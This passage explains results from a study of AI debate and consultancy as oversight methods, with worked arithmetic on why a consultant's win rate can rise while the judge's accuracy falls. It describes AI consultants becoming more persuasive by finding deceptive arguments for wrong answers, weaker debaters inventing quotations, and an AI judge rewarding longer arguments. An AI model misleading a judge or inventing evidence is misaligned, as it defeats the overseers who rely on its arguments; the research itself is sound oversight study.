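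Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher Elo ratings. All the debaters won more often when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive.

The same methods of selecting and revising arguments made consultants more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy fell instead of rising as it had with debaters. Polling the AI judge several times and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by four percentage points after debates and lowered it slightly after consultancies.

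### Why the same score can mean opposite things

A consultant's win rate adds together two kinds of success. Suppose a consultant persuades the judge 80 per cent of the time when defending the right answer and 40 per cent of the time when defending the wrong one, and defends each equally often. The win rate is 60 per cent. The judge is right when persuaded of a correct answer or unpersuaded of a wrong one, so the judge's accuracy is

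(80 + 60) / 2 = 70 per cent.

If better arguments raise the two figures to 85 and 65 per cent, the win rate rises to 75 per cent, but accuracy falls to

(85 + 35) / 2 = 60 per cent.

The judge's accuracy would have risen if the improvement had been larger for right answers than for wrong ones. The win rate alone can't show whether it was, because separating wins for right answers from wins for wrong ones requires the answer key.

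In debate, a debater's overall rating combines its strength when arguing for the correct answer with its strength when arguing for the wrong one, but the judge's accuracy depends on the gap between the two. If the rating for correct answers is 100 points higher than the rating for wrong ones, the judge should be right 64 per cent of the time. If better arguments help both sides equally, the overall rating rises but the judge's accuracy stays the same.

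Khan and colleagues suggest that their consultants were already good at defending correct answers, because developers had trained the underlying models on human feedback. Further selection could therefore help more with defending wrong answers, by finding deceptive arguments. In debate, an opponent could answer those arguments. Quotations probably mattered too. More persuasive debaters used more quotations that the software had verified, while weaker debaters invented more of their quotations. A debater defending the right answer will usually find better quotations in the story, so a judge who rewards real evidence will tend to choose the right answer.

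If that explanation is right, Elo ratings may stop tracking accuracy on tasks where debaters have nothing verified to quote. The ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to evidence. When the researchers asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer arguments received higher ratings from the AI judge, so they rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. They also warn that their debaters were models trained to be fairly honest, and that it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones.
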